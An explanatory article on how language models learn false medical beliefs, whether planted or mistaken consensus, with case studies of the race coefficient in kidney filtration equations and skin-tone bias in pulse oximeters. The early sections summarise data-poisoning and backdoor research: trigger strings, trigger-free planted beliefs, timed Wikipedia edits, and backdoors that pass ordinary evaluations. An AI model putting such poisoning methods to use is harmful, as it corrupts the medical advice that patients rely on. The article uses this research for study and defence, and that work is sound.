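# Planted Falsehoods and Mistaken Medical Consensus in AI Training Data

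## How false beliefs enter a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a vast body of writing, and along with grammar and style it absorbs claims about the world, including some false claims about medicine. Someone may have planted a false claim so that models would learn it, or recognised experts may have believed, published and taught it for years before anyone found the mistake. Computer-security researchers have written a good deal about planted falsehoods but much less about the honest mistakes of medical authorities, although a model learns both in the same way.

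### Pretraining

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual two stages of training. During *pretraining*, developers train a network on large, uncurated datasets scraped from the internet. They adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The result is called a base model. During *post-training*, they turn this base model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests.

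Pretraining reduces the model's loss. For a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, …, the loss is the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The formula has no term for whether the passage is true. Suppose a fraction c of the documents on some question give the same false answer, the rest give the correct one, and nothing in the wording distinguishes the two groups. If the model puts probability p on the false answer, its average loss is −c log p − (1 − c) log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = c, so an ideal predictor gives the false answer as often as the documents do.

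The *contamination fraction* c is the share of documents on a question that state the false answer. It can be large even when those documents are a tiny part of the whole corpus. If a billion documents include 200 about a rare drug interaction, and someone adds 300 false ones, the additions make up 0.00003% of the corpus but 60% of the documents on that interaction.

Real models also need repetition to learn facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) explains that they encode frequent facts strongly and rare ones weakly because they train on raw text rather than a curated database. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts during pretraining and tracked the probabilities the model assigned to them. The model learned each fact through many small updates and gradually forgot it unless it appeared again. *LMEnt*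 (2025) found that over each stretch of 20,000 training steps, a model learned some facts and forgot others. Someone who plants a falsehood therefore has to repeat it, whereas lecture notes, exam questions and patient leaflets already repeat a standard textbook's mistakes.

Training might still favour the correct answer when documents disagree. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with small models and mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The study measured the probability of the correct solution as a share of the combined probability of that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have written. A model that copied the proportions of its data would score 50%. When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59.0% at 86 million parameters,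 the largest size in the main experiment, and smaller models showed no preference. When the wrong solutions consistently applied a single false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, and much of the shortfall arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Models of up to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast between random and consistent errors. Once consistent false solutions outnumbered correct ones, the model usually favoured the false answer, ranking it higher in 72% of pairs when 60% of solutions were false and in 90% of pairs when 80% were.

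Nearly all of these experiments use synthetic arithmetic, and Krestnikov makes no claim about production models. One false rule, which spoiled only the first multiplication in each derivation, lost ground to the correct answer, so consistency is not the whole explanation. Still, the results suggest that something similar could happen in medicine. If a hundred doctors each misremember a dose differently, their errors are scattered, and training may partly discount them. A wrong dose in a reference table that everyone copies repeats one error in the same form, as does a competent campaign of planted text. These experiments give little reason to expect that training will filter out either.

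A language model can also confuse what sounds true with what is true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested published checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the open model OLMo 3. They prompted each checkpoint with claims that were obviously true or obviously false, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan, and then tested it on claims where first impressions mislead, such as the true statement that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As training went on, the model switched back and forth between tracking what was true and tracking what sounded true, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady. The test was deliberately simple, but more pretraining did not reliably fix the problem, and a belief that a whole profession accepted will usually sound true.

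The contamination fraction also rises when developers leave correct documents out of the training data, just as it does when false ones are added. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a base model, compared the model's answers with and without web search, then checked the training corpus for the pages that would have helped. More than 60% of those pages were missing. Some had been left out during source selection, and later filters had discarded others. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) notes that almost all research on attacks studies inserted or altered text, and hardly any studies deletion.

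### Later training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on example conversations that contain the answers they want. Developers often then train it on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to train the language model to give answers that people prefer. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a second model. In both methods, raters can reward only what they recognise as good, so a doctor who learned a mistaken rule at medical school is likely to prefer an answer that repeats it.

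Some companies also train toward written principles. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states that the company's model, Claude, should match its confidence to the evidence, even where official scientific or government bodies disagree. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction can override, and the company concedes that training sometimes teaches behaviour that conflicts with its Model Spec. Such principles govern how a model should handle a claim but do not supply medical facts, such as the correct dose of a drug.

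Post-training seems to leave facts stored in roughly the same places in a model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of two model families, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They ran a model on a true statement ("The city of Paris is in France") and a similar false one ("The city of Seattle is in France"), then copied the internal state from the true run into the false run, one position and layer at a time. If the copy moved the model's output from "false" towards "true", they inferred that the location helped to store the fact. For Llama, the maps of these locations before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Internal states copied from the base model into the post-trained model almost always still worked. Copying in the other direction often failed, which implies that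 post-training had added new representations alongside the old ones.

These were simple statements about cities, numbers and translated words, and a belief may change even if its location does not. The result fits with poisoning experiments in which false beliefs from pretraining survived post-training. It also fits with a warning from the developers of *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* that gaps in knowledge are hard to fill later and that intensive fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can make a model invent more. After post-training, an assistant may word a false belief more carefully, or not express it, and still hold it.

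### Planted falsehoods and consensus errors

Putting a false claim into training data on purpose so that a model will learn it is called *data poisoning*, and the claim is a *planted falsehood*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines poisoning attacks broadly, as adversarial attacks during the training stage. It documents few cases outside the laboratory (Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, Gmail's spam filter, and a service for sharing malware samples), and none is medical. Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Someone who only publishes a false web page can poison the data but not the model in this sense.

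A *consensus error* is a false or harmful belief that recognised experts published and taught in good faith. It involves no adversary, so it falls outside NIST's definition.

Three properties help to distinguish planted falsehoods from consensus errors: the author's intent, the contamination fraction and the standing of the source. These properties don't always combine as expected, with planted falsehoods being malicious claims on a few disreputable websites and consensus errors being honest claims in every textbook. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia by timing edits to land in the periodic snapshots that dataset builders use. A false dose inserted into a drug's article this way would be malicious and might be in only one document among thousands, but it would have the standing of a source that developers often give extra weight. A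 consensus error can lose its standing while its contamination fraction stays high. American kidney specialists dropped the race coefficient from their equations in 2021, but models can still learn from two decades of papers that used it.

Whether a falsehood counts as planted or mistaken depends on its author's intent, the one property that training cannot detect. The loss on a false sentence is the same whoever wrote it. The fraction of the training data that is contaminated does affect what a model learns, and a source's standing may also affect it through style. Krestnikov cites earlier work in which models trained on conflicting documents followed the more formal and better-presented ones. This tendency favours both mistaken guidelines and well-forged journal articles.

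### False, outdated, harmful and disputed claims

People often use the word "misinformation" for claims that have little in common. A *false* claim conflicts with the facts. One belief that Zhang and colleagues planted, that California is larger than Texas, is false but would hurt hardly anyone.

An *outdated* claim was a fair statement of knowledge or practice when its author wrote it. A 1990 textbook that gave zidovudine alone as the standard treatment for HIV was correct at the time, but combinations of drugs replaced that treatment in the mid-1990s. A model makes a mistake when it repeats the old claim in answer to a question about today. *Superseded advice* is guidance that its issuing body has replaced, whether the guidance was wrong all along or something better became available. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* avoids part of this problem by testing the model's memory on facts that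 do not change over time and relying on search for recent ones.

Whether a claim is *harmful* depends on what people do with it. Anthropic treats some accurate information as hazardous, such as detailed instructions for a chemical weapon. It gives maximum medication doses as a borderline case, where a doctor may have a good reason to ask and someone else may not. A filter that removes dangerous text will therefore remove some truths and pass many falsehoods. The definition of consensus error includes harmful beliefs because a rule of practice, such as a higher threshold for treating one group of patients, can injure people even though it is not strictly true or false.

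A claim is *disputed* when informed people disagree about it and the evidence has not settled it, or when they agree on the evidence but weigh the benefits and risks differently. British and American bodies, for instance, have long recommended different starting ages for routine mammograms. A model that gives one age as though no other existed misreports how settled the question is, even though it has not stated a falsehood. A single paper that contradicts a well-supported finding does not make the finding disputed, though someone who plants false papers may want it to look disputed.

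### Poisoning with and without a trigger

A *trigger* is a word or pattern in a prompt that activates behaviour planted during training. NIST calls attacks that depend on a trigger *backdoor poisoning*. Fendley and colleagues report that in some of the earliest attacks on language models, the trigger was a meaningless string such as "cf". *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) observes that the usual evaluations can fail to reveal the attack because the model behaves normally without its trigger. One of the backdoors that Zhang and colleagues built made a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned and clean models were indistinguishable by the same measure of gibberish.

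Other poisoning needs no trigger. To plant a false belief about Texas and California, Zhang and colleagues wrote training dialogues in which the assistant always gave the wrong answer. They aimed to affect anyone who raised the subject in ordinary words. Fendley and colleagues call this an "identity trigger" because the attacker does not have to change the prompt.

In medicine, whether a falsehood needs a trigger matters most for testing. A model with a backdoor could pass a licensing exam and still recommend a dangerous dose whenever a prompt contained a certain odd phrase. A false belief without a trigger affects far more patients, but an exam question on the subject would expose it if the answer key is right. A consensus error also needs no trigger, but an exam could miss it because the answer key may well contain the same mistake.

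### Three questions for every case

The same questions apply to a forged web page and to a mistaken guideline.

1. Can the error be detected? A comparison with a trusted guideline or database can catch a planted falsehood. It will confirm a consensus error for as long as the guideline shares it, and then only evidence that does not depend on the belief, such as directly measured kidney function, can show the mistake.
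2. Can it be traced? This means finding the documents that taught the claim to the model, and also their *provenance*: who wrote them, when, and on what evidence. A poisoner has reason to hide all of this. A guideline committee usually signs its work, but thousands of later authors may have copied it without attribution.
3. How can it be corrected? Developers can remove documents, retrain the model or give it newer sources to consult. For a consensus error, somebody must also persuade the body that issued the advice, and the older text will still outnumber the correction for years.

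## The race coefficient in kidney function equations

For about two decades, American laboratories reported better kidney function for a Black patient than for anyone else with the same blood test result, age and sex. The adjustment came from equations that kidney specialists published in 1999 and 2009. In 2021, two professional bodies told doctors to stop using it. Researchers could measure kidney function directly throughout this period, and their measurements supported one part of the belief behind the adjustment but undermined others.

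### Measured and estimated filtration

The *glomerular filtration rate* (GFR) is the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Doctors express it in millilitres per minute, scaled to a standard body surface area of 1.73 square metres. A healthy young adult has a GFR of around 100, and a value that stays below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease. Staff can measure GFR directly by giving the patient a substance that the kidneys filter out, such as iothalamate or iohexol, and tracking how fast it leaves the blood or enters the urine. The procedure takes hours and costs too much for routine use.

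Laboratories therefore estimate GFR from *creatinine*, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove. Suppose a person makes 1,440 mg of creatinine a day, which is 1 mg a minute, and all of it leaves by filtration. If the blood level holds steady at 1 mg per decilitre, or 0.01 mg per millilitre, the kidneys must be filtering 100 millilitres a minute. In general:

GFR = creatinine production per minute ÷ creatinine concentration in the blood

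This is an approximation, because the kidneys also secrete some creatinine and the gut may remove a little. A larger problem is that a blood test measures only the concentration, and a high result can mean either that the kidneys filter slowly or that the body makes a lot of creatinine. An equation for *estimated GFR* (eGFR) therefore has to estimate the production rate from the patient information the laboratory has. Age and sex help because older people and women have less muscle on average, and the American equations also used race.

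### How the coefficient arose

In 1999, Levey and colleagues fitted an equation to GFR measurements from 1,628 people in the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study, a trial in kidney patients. About 12% of the patients, some 200 people, were Black, and study staff had assigned their race, according to the review *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. The equation multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.180. Sadovsky, in *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest for American family doctors, relayed the finding that age, sex and ethnicity made the estimates more accurate. He reported that laboratories could adopt the equation if they had those details when they took the blood.

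Most American laboratories eventually did. The version that became standard used creatinine (Scr, in mg/dL), age, sex and race:

eGFR = 175 × Scr^−1.154 × age^−0.203 × 0.742 [if female] × 1.212 [if Black]

Every patient in the MDRD data had kidney disease, and the equation gave results that were too low for people with healthier kidneys. A research group with US government funding, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), set out to fix this. It pooled ten studies with 8,254 participants, 31.5% of them Black, and fitted the logarithm of measured GFR to creatinine, age, sex and race, with "Black" and "everyone else" as the only two racial categories. Because the group worked in logarithms, each term in the finished equation multiplies the result. The 2009 CKD-EPI equation is:

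eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

Here κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. Creatinine affects the estimate through the "max" factor when it is above κ and through the "min" factor when it is below κ, because the other factor then equals 1.

The coefficient of 1.159 means that, among participants with the same creatinine, age and sex, measured GFR was on average 15.9% higher in Black participants. At the same GFR, their creatinine was about 13% higher, since 1.159 raised to the power 1/1.209 is 1.13. Later authors have confused these two differences. The review *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* gives 15.9% as the difference in creatinine. It also misprints the coefficient as 1.59, which would raise a GFR of 20 to almost 32.

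Until 2021, laboratory reports typically listed two GFR values, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, the kidney specialist Pranav Garimella told HCPLive (2026). Doctors used whichever value seemed to apply.

### A patient near the transplant threshold

Consider a man of 50 with a creatinine of 3.6 mg/dL. Dividing by κ gives 4, so the 2009 equation without the race term becomes:

141 × 4^−1.209 × 0.993^50 = 141 × 0.187 × 0.704 ≈ 18.6

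If the laboratory records him as Black, it multiplies his estimated GFR by 1.159 and reports 21.5. The MDRD equation gives 18.0 without its race coefficient and 21.9 with it. American rules let a patient who is not yet on dialysis start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant once GFR is 20 or lower. Being recorded as Black therefore stops this man from qualifying, although a white man with the same blood test result would qualify.

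Under the 2009 equation, a 50-year-old white man reaches the threshold for the kidney transplant waiting list, a GFR of 20, when his creatinine rises to about 3.39. A Black man of the same age reaches it at about 3.83, when the equation without its race term would put his GFR at 17.3. If his GFR falls by two points a year, the race term delays the start of his wait by about 16 months. Under the equation that replaced this one in 2021, both men reach the threshold at a creatinine of about 3.56.

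The man's true GFR might be 18 or 23, and only a direct measurement could determine it.

### Which parts of the belief failed

Doctors who used the coefficient relied on a chain of claims: that Black people in the studies had more creatinine at a given GFR, that this was because they had more muscle, and that a doctor should therefore raise the GFR estimate for each individual Black patient.

The average difference has held up, at least among American research volunteers. *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD* (Hsu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,248 adults with chronic kidney disease, 458 of them Black, whose GFR was measured with iothalamate. At the same age, sex and measured GFR, the Black participants had 10.7% more creatinine in their blood. In an equation fitted to this group, the race term raised estimated GFR by 12.8% (confidence interval 9.7% to 15.9%).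 That is lower than the 15.9% in the 2009 equation and well below the 21.2% in the MDRD equation, so the size of the correction depends on whom researchers sample. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration* reports that the correction's value is unclear outside the United States.

The muscle explanation held up much worse. It had looked reasonable because muscle is the main source of creatinine, and the CKD-EPI group itself described age, sex and race as stand-ins for influences such as muscle mass. *Higher serum creatinine concentrations in black patients with chronic kidney disease* (Hsu, Johansen and colleagues, 2008) tested it in people on dialysis, whose own kidneys remove little creatinine. Black patients still had higher creatinine levels after adjustment for height, weight and laboratory signs of nutrition, a difference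 that the paper's subtitle places "beyond nutritional status and body composition".

If muscle caused the difference, adding a measure of muscle to the equation should shrink the race term towards zero. Hsu and colleagues tested this with the 2021 data by adding fat-free mass, which they estimated from the body's resistance to a weak current. Black participants had more fat-free mass on average (62.3 kg against 58.6 kg), but adding it reduced the race term only from 12.8% to 12.4%. Adding the amount of creatinine in a day's urine, a fairly direct sign of how much the body makes, brought the term down to 10.7%. With height, fat-free mass, urinary creatinine and another electrical measure of body composition all in the equation, 8.7% remained. Fat-free mass estimated this way is an imperfect gauge of muscle, so muscle may matter somewhat more than these figures suggest, but most of the difference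 is still unexplained. The kidneys' secretion of creatinine did not differ by race. Removal through the gut might, but the study did not measure it.

Genetic ancestry predicted GFR about as well as reported race did, but the researchers did not conclude that the cause is biological. Ancestry and reported race are closely correlated in the United States, so either one could be standing in for income, diet or something else that differs between the groups.

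Applying a group average to an individual is harder to judge, because every equation of this kind does it. A 70-year-old woman's result assumes that she has the average muscle mass of women her age. Race is a weaker basis for this than age, because laboratories know a patient's age exactly, whereas studies define race inconsistently and the equation allows only two values for it. Someone with one Black and one white parent gets either the whole correction or none of it. The correction is also small compared with the errors that remain after it. Even with race in the equation, only 42% of Black participants in the 2021 data had an estimate within 10% of their measured GFR, though 86% were within 30%. Adding 16% to a patient's result makes it more accurate if his creatinine is high for his GFR and less accurate if it is not, and a doctor cannot tell from the laboratory report which is the case.

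The coefficient is therefore a mixed case of consensus error. Direct measurement, an independent check that should expose a mistaken consensus, largely confirmed the average difference. But the explanation for it failed, and doctors were too confident in applying the number to individuals. Some language models still repeat the failed explanation, telling users that Black patients need the correction because they have more muscle.

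### The critics and the reply to them

Becker's *The Future of Race-Based Clinical Algorithms* collects the main objections. Medical records misstate the race of a significant share of patients and rarely reflect that some belong to more than one group. A correction that raises Black patients' results also means they must become sicker than white patients to qualify for the same treatment. Becker quotes a 2020 paper by Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, who warned that doctors who build race into their tools may come to see racial disparities as facts of nature rather than as injustices that people could correct. Their paper also surveyed other formulas that adjust for race, such as those used in heart failure. By then, several hospital systems had stopped using the race-based equation, and members of Congress had asked a federal health agency to review the use of race in clinical algorithms.

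One can accept the average difference in creatinine and still hold most of these objections, because they concern who is harmed when an estimate is wrong. Black Americans already suffer a disproportionate share of kidney failure, and an estimate that is too high delays a specialist referral or a place on the transplant list.

Other critics argued that the coefficient was inaccurate. In January 2021, Zelnick and colleagues reported that the 2009 equation overestimated GFR in Black participants with a measured GFR below 45 in a large American kidney study, and that dropping the coefficient seemed to remove most of the error. They suggested using the equation without the coefficient more widely.

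In *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates and the CKD-EPI Equation*, Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) went back to the same study and reproduced the result. The estimates for those Black participants were too high by 4.0 on average. The estimates were also too high, by 3.2, for the other participants whose measured GFR was below 45, to whom the coefficient had never applied.

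The reason is statistical. Call the estimate E and the measured value M, and suppose the equation is well calibrated, so that people who share an estimate have an average measured GFR equal to it. The covariance of E and M is then equal to the variance of E, and it follows that:

Cov(E − M, M) = Var(E) − Var(M)

The right-hand side is negative because estimates miss some of the differences between people and so vary less than measured values. E − M therefore tends to be high where M is low. In patients selected for low measured GFR, the estimates will look too high even if the equation is perfectly calibrated. When the researchers grouped Black participants by their estimate instead, those with an eGFR below 45 had an average error of −0.7, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

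This answers Zelnick and colleagues' claim about accuracy but doesn't quite resolve their concern. A patient whose true GFR has fallen to 18 has good reason to ask how often people in that position get an estimate above 20, and this happens often to patients of every race. Removing the coefficient would have changed the estimates only for Black patients. Dividing by 1.159 lowers the average estimate for the Black participants with low measured GFR from 35.9 to about 31.0, against a true average of 31.9, while the error for the other participants stays at 3.2. Whether this is a correction or a new inequality depends on which kind of fairness one wants from the equation.

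### The task force and the 2021 equation

The National Kidney Foundation (NKF) and the American Society of Nephrology (ASN) set up a joint task force in July 2020. It worked for ten months and judged the candidate methods on six attributes, as *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* also recounts. These included accuracy against measured GFR and practical matters such as whether laboratories could run the necessary tests. On 23 September 2021, the NKF's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* (2021) announced the task force's recommendations that laboratories adopt a new CKD-EPI creatinine equation with no race term and that doctors make more use of *cystatin C*, another substance in the blood, to confirm creatinine results.

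Four of the researchers who built the new equation also sat on the task force. They had gone back to the 2009 data and fitted the equation again without telling it anyone's race:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

The values of κ are unchanged, and α is now −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. All the other constants also changed slightly, so the 2021 equation differs from the approach some hospitals had adopted on their own. They had kept the 2009 equation and given every patient the non-Black result.

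The CKD-EPI group compared these options in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, from 12 further studies. The table shows the median error of each equation against measured GFR, in mL/min per 1.73 m².

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 creatinine, with coefficient | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 creatinine, coefficient dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
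| 2021 creatinine | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2021 creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |
| 2012 cystatin C alone | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low |

The old equation overestimated kidney function more in Black participants than in others. The new creatinine equation errs by about the same amount in both groups, but in opposite directions, and the gap between the groups has grown from 3.2 to 7.6. Some of this is uncertain. There were few Black participants, and when the researchers adjusted for differences in how the studies had measured GFR, the old equation no longer overestimated kidney function in Black participants but underestimated it in everyone else, and the gap was still 3.2.

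By another measure, the 2021 equation's accuracy differs less between Black participants and others. Its estimates fell within 30% of measured GFR for 87.2% of Black participants and 86.5% of others, compared with 85.1% and 89.5% for the 2009 equation.

No choice of constants can close the gap between the groups' median errors. If two groups differ in GFR at the same creatinine, an equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex must still produce the same estimate for both, so changing the constants only changes how the error is divided between them. The CKD-EPI group checked this by reweighting its data so that the share of Black participants ranged from 0% to 100%, which shifted both groups' errors but left the gap between them unchanged.

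Cystatin C largely avoids the problem. Cells throughout the body make it, and in Hsu and colleagues' 2021 data its level differed by 0.03% between Black and non-Black participants with the same age, sex and measured GFR. An equation based on it was off by 0.33 in Black participants and 0.29 in others, and adding a race term did not improve it. The drawbacks are cost and the need to standardise the test between laboratories. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a later systematic review, also describes race-free creatinine equations as difficult to get right and cystatin C as promising.

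### The defence of the coefficient, and Europe's choice

Researchers who defended the original coefficient accepted that race is a poor category but argued for keeping it on grounds of accuracy. Hsu and colleagues wrote that their 2021 data did not support removing race from creatinine equations, because doing so would add a systematic error that would mostly harm Black patients. A GFR estimate that is too low can harm patients because doctors stop metformin, a common diabetes drug, at low GFR and may withhold scans that need a contrast agent. Hsu and colleagues thought switching to cystatin C was a better way to eliminate race.

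Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues more bluntly that the old equation treated people equally in the sense that matters, because it gave Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR the same treatment recommendation. The 2021 equation gives higher results for everyone who is not Black, and he cites a projection that it would remove the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million of them. The CKD-EPI group's own projection, based on national surveys from 1999 to 2002, was a smaller net fall in cases, from 25.2 to 22.0 million, with a rise among Black adults from 4.6 to 5.2 million.

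Judging by the validation data, many of those diagnoses were probably right. The 2009 equation was almost unbiased in non-Black participants, so raising their results by several points will tend to make doctors miss real disease. However, Williams's claim of equal treatment is only approximately true. In the same data, the old equation erred by 3.7 points in Black participants and 0.5 in the rest, and a patient just above a threshold could lose a year or more because of the difference.

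The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine still supports the 2009 equation, but without a separate value for Black patients, according to the review *CYSTATIN C*. It reasoned that Black people make up a smaller part of Europe's population and that the 2009 equation is more accurate than the 2021 equation for everybody else. In the American validation data, moving to the 2021 equation would raise the error for non-Black patients from 0.5 to 3.9. The federation also recommends more use of cystatin C.

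Supporters of this policy can easily overlook its drawback for Black patients in Paris or London. These patients are assessed with the 2009 equation without the coefficient, which was the least accurate option for Black participants in the American data, giving estimates that were 7.1 too low. It is uncertain how well that figure applies in Europe, because the coefficient came from American samples and may be smaller or absent elsewhere.

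The European Kidney Function Consortium (EKFC) developed an alternative equation that compares a patient's creatinine with Q, a typical value for healthy people in the population. The data behind the first version included no Black patients, according to *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, though a later version based on cystatin C did. Researchers have since validated the creatinine equation in the United States with American Q-values, as *Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates* mentions. The method avoids a race multiplier but still requires someone to decide which population a patient belongs to.

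That decision also matters for patients who are neither Black nor white. An equation without a race term can still reflect the average body of the people in its data. Early data from India showed that the 2009 equation substantially overestimated GFR, which led to the study *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population*. It measured GFR directly in 412 people. The 2021 equation generally gives non-Black patients a higher result than the 2009 one did, so it would be expected to overestimate by more.

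### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for distributing donated organs in the United States, took the first of its two steps on 27 July 2022, when it prohibited race-based eGFR in transplant decisions. Lyden, Miller and colleagues explain in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (2024) that programmes could choose any formula without a race variable, so the rule did not impose the 2021 equation. The change helped future candidates but not Black patients already on the list, who had started waiting later than they would have under a race-neutral formula.

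The second step, in force from 5 January 2023, applied retrospectively to Black candidates who had joined the list before the July 2022 rule. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race inclusive eGFR calculations* offers them the waiting time they would have had if their doctors had used a race-neutral calculation. UNOS's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* (2023) required hospitals to review their lists, notify every candidate before and after the review, apply for the changes and confirm in writing that they had finished, all by 3 January 2024. The evidence for a change is an old creatinine result, which may be in another clinic's files and which patients could sometimes supply themselves. In June 2025, OPTN's board approved *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025), which updated the hospitals'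 continuing duties from that September.

By June 2025, 21,119 transplant candidates had received extra waiting time, according to a study by Khazanchi and colleagues summarised in HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants*. The study covered 181,314 candidates, 31.1% of them Black, and the number who received extra time equals more than a third of the Black candidates. The median gain was 1.7 years, which is large compared with the usual wait of three to five years that Word In Black's *Ending race based test helps Black kidney patients* (2026) cites from the National Kidney Foundation.

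Khazanchi and colleagues also compared transplant rates before and after the policy to see whether the extra time led to transplants. They found 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, according to epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026). The study was quasi-experimental, without random assignment, so other changes in the same years could have contributed. The rise was short-lived, and ConsultantLive's *OPTN policy gave back time to waitlisted Black kidney candidates* reports that rates have since been declining. One would expect roughly this pattern from a single correction, because it moves a group of people up the queue at once and adds no kidneys. In August 2026, Brevard's *Kidney disease disproportionately affects Black Americans. Organ donation can help change that* put the number of Black patients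 still waiting at 27,487.

The remedy helps only people who were on a waiting list. It cannot help patients who died before 2023, or those whose doctors saw a reassuring eGFR and never referred them. In October 2026, five years after the task force reported, *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) described adoption of the new equation by American health systems as uneven.

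## Pulse oximeters that read too high on darker skin

A pulse oximeter is a device, usually clipped to a finger, that shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Hospitals use it routinely, and many households bought one during the COVID-19 pandemic. On darker skin it tends to read too high, so a patient can be short of oxygen while the display shows a safe figure. The error comes from the device's optics and calibration, and it enters medical records as ordinary readings, unlike the race coefficient that kidney specialists published, which anyone could look up and dispute.

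### From light to an oxygen figure

Arterial oxygen saturation is the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. The reference method is to draw blood from an artery and analyse it with a laboratory instrument. Doctors call that result SaO₂ and the oximeter's estimate SpO₂.

The estimate relies on colour. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more red light than haemoglobin with oxygen, and for infrared light the reverse is true. Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues (2023), in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, set out the calculation. The device sends red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through the finger and measures how much reaches the other side. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, and the light dips. Bone, skin and veins absorb a roughly constant amount, so the dip isolates the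 arterial blood. If A is the light intensity between beats and B the intensity at the peak of the pulse, then for each colour:

(A − B) ÷ B = ε × ΔC × l

Here ε is how strongly the blood absorbs that colour, ΔC is the change in haemoglobin concentration and l is the distance the light travels. Dividing the red result by the infrared one removes ΔC:

R = (ε₆₆₀ × l₆₆₀) ÷ (ε₉₄₀ × l₉₄₀)

Each ε depends on the saturation S, because ε = S × ε(with oxygen) + (1 − S) × ε(without oxygen). The oximeter measures R. If the ratio of the two path lengths is the same in everyone, each value of R corresponds to one value of S, and the oximeter can look up S in a stored table.

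Quaresima, Ferrari and Scholkmann (2024) explain in *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* that manufacturers fill in the table by experiment, separately for each device. The manufacturers lower volunteers' oxygen in stages, take arterial blood at each stage and record the R and SaO₂ values together. A textbook approximation to the result is SpO₂ = 110 − 25R, which gives 88% when R is 0.88 and 92% when R is 0.72. Anything that lowers R by 0.16 without changing the blood will turn a worrying reading of 88% into an acceptable 92%.

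### How skin pigment affects the reading

In theory, pigment would not affect the reading if the red light had a single wavelength. If melanin let through half of that light, it would halve both A and B, and (A − B) ÷ B would stay the same. But most oximeters use light-emitting diodes (LEDs), which emit a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more. The red light that gets through dark skin therefore has a slightly longer wavelength on average, which blood without oxygen absorbs less. The red dip shrinks, R falls and the reading rises.

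Blaney and Fantini (2026) simulated LEDs and lasers in *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement*. The calibration curve depended on melanin with LEDs but not with lasers, which emit almost a single wavelength. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a pilot study in people, found the bias in LED oximeters but not in a laser one, though a small study can easily miss a small difference. Al-Halawani and colleagues suggest another cause, that melanin and scattering change the path the light takes. R also fell as melanin rose in *Monte Carlo simulation of the effect of melanin concentration on light–tissue interactions*. Under either explanation, a single calibration table cannot fit everyone.

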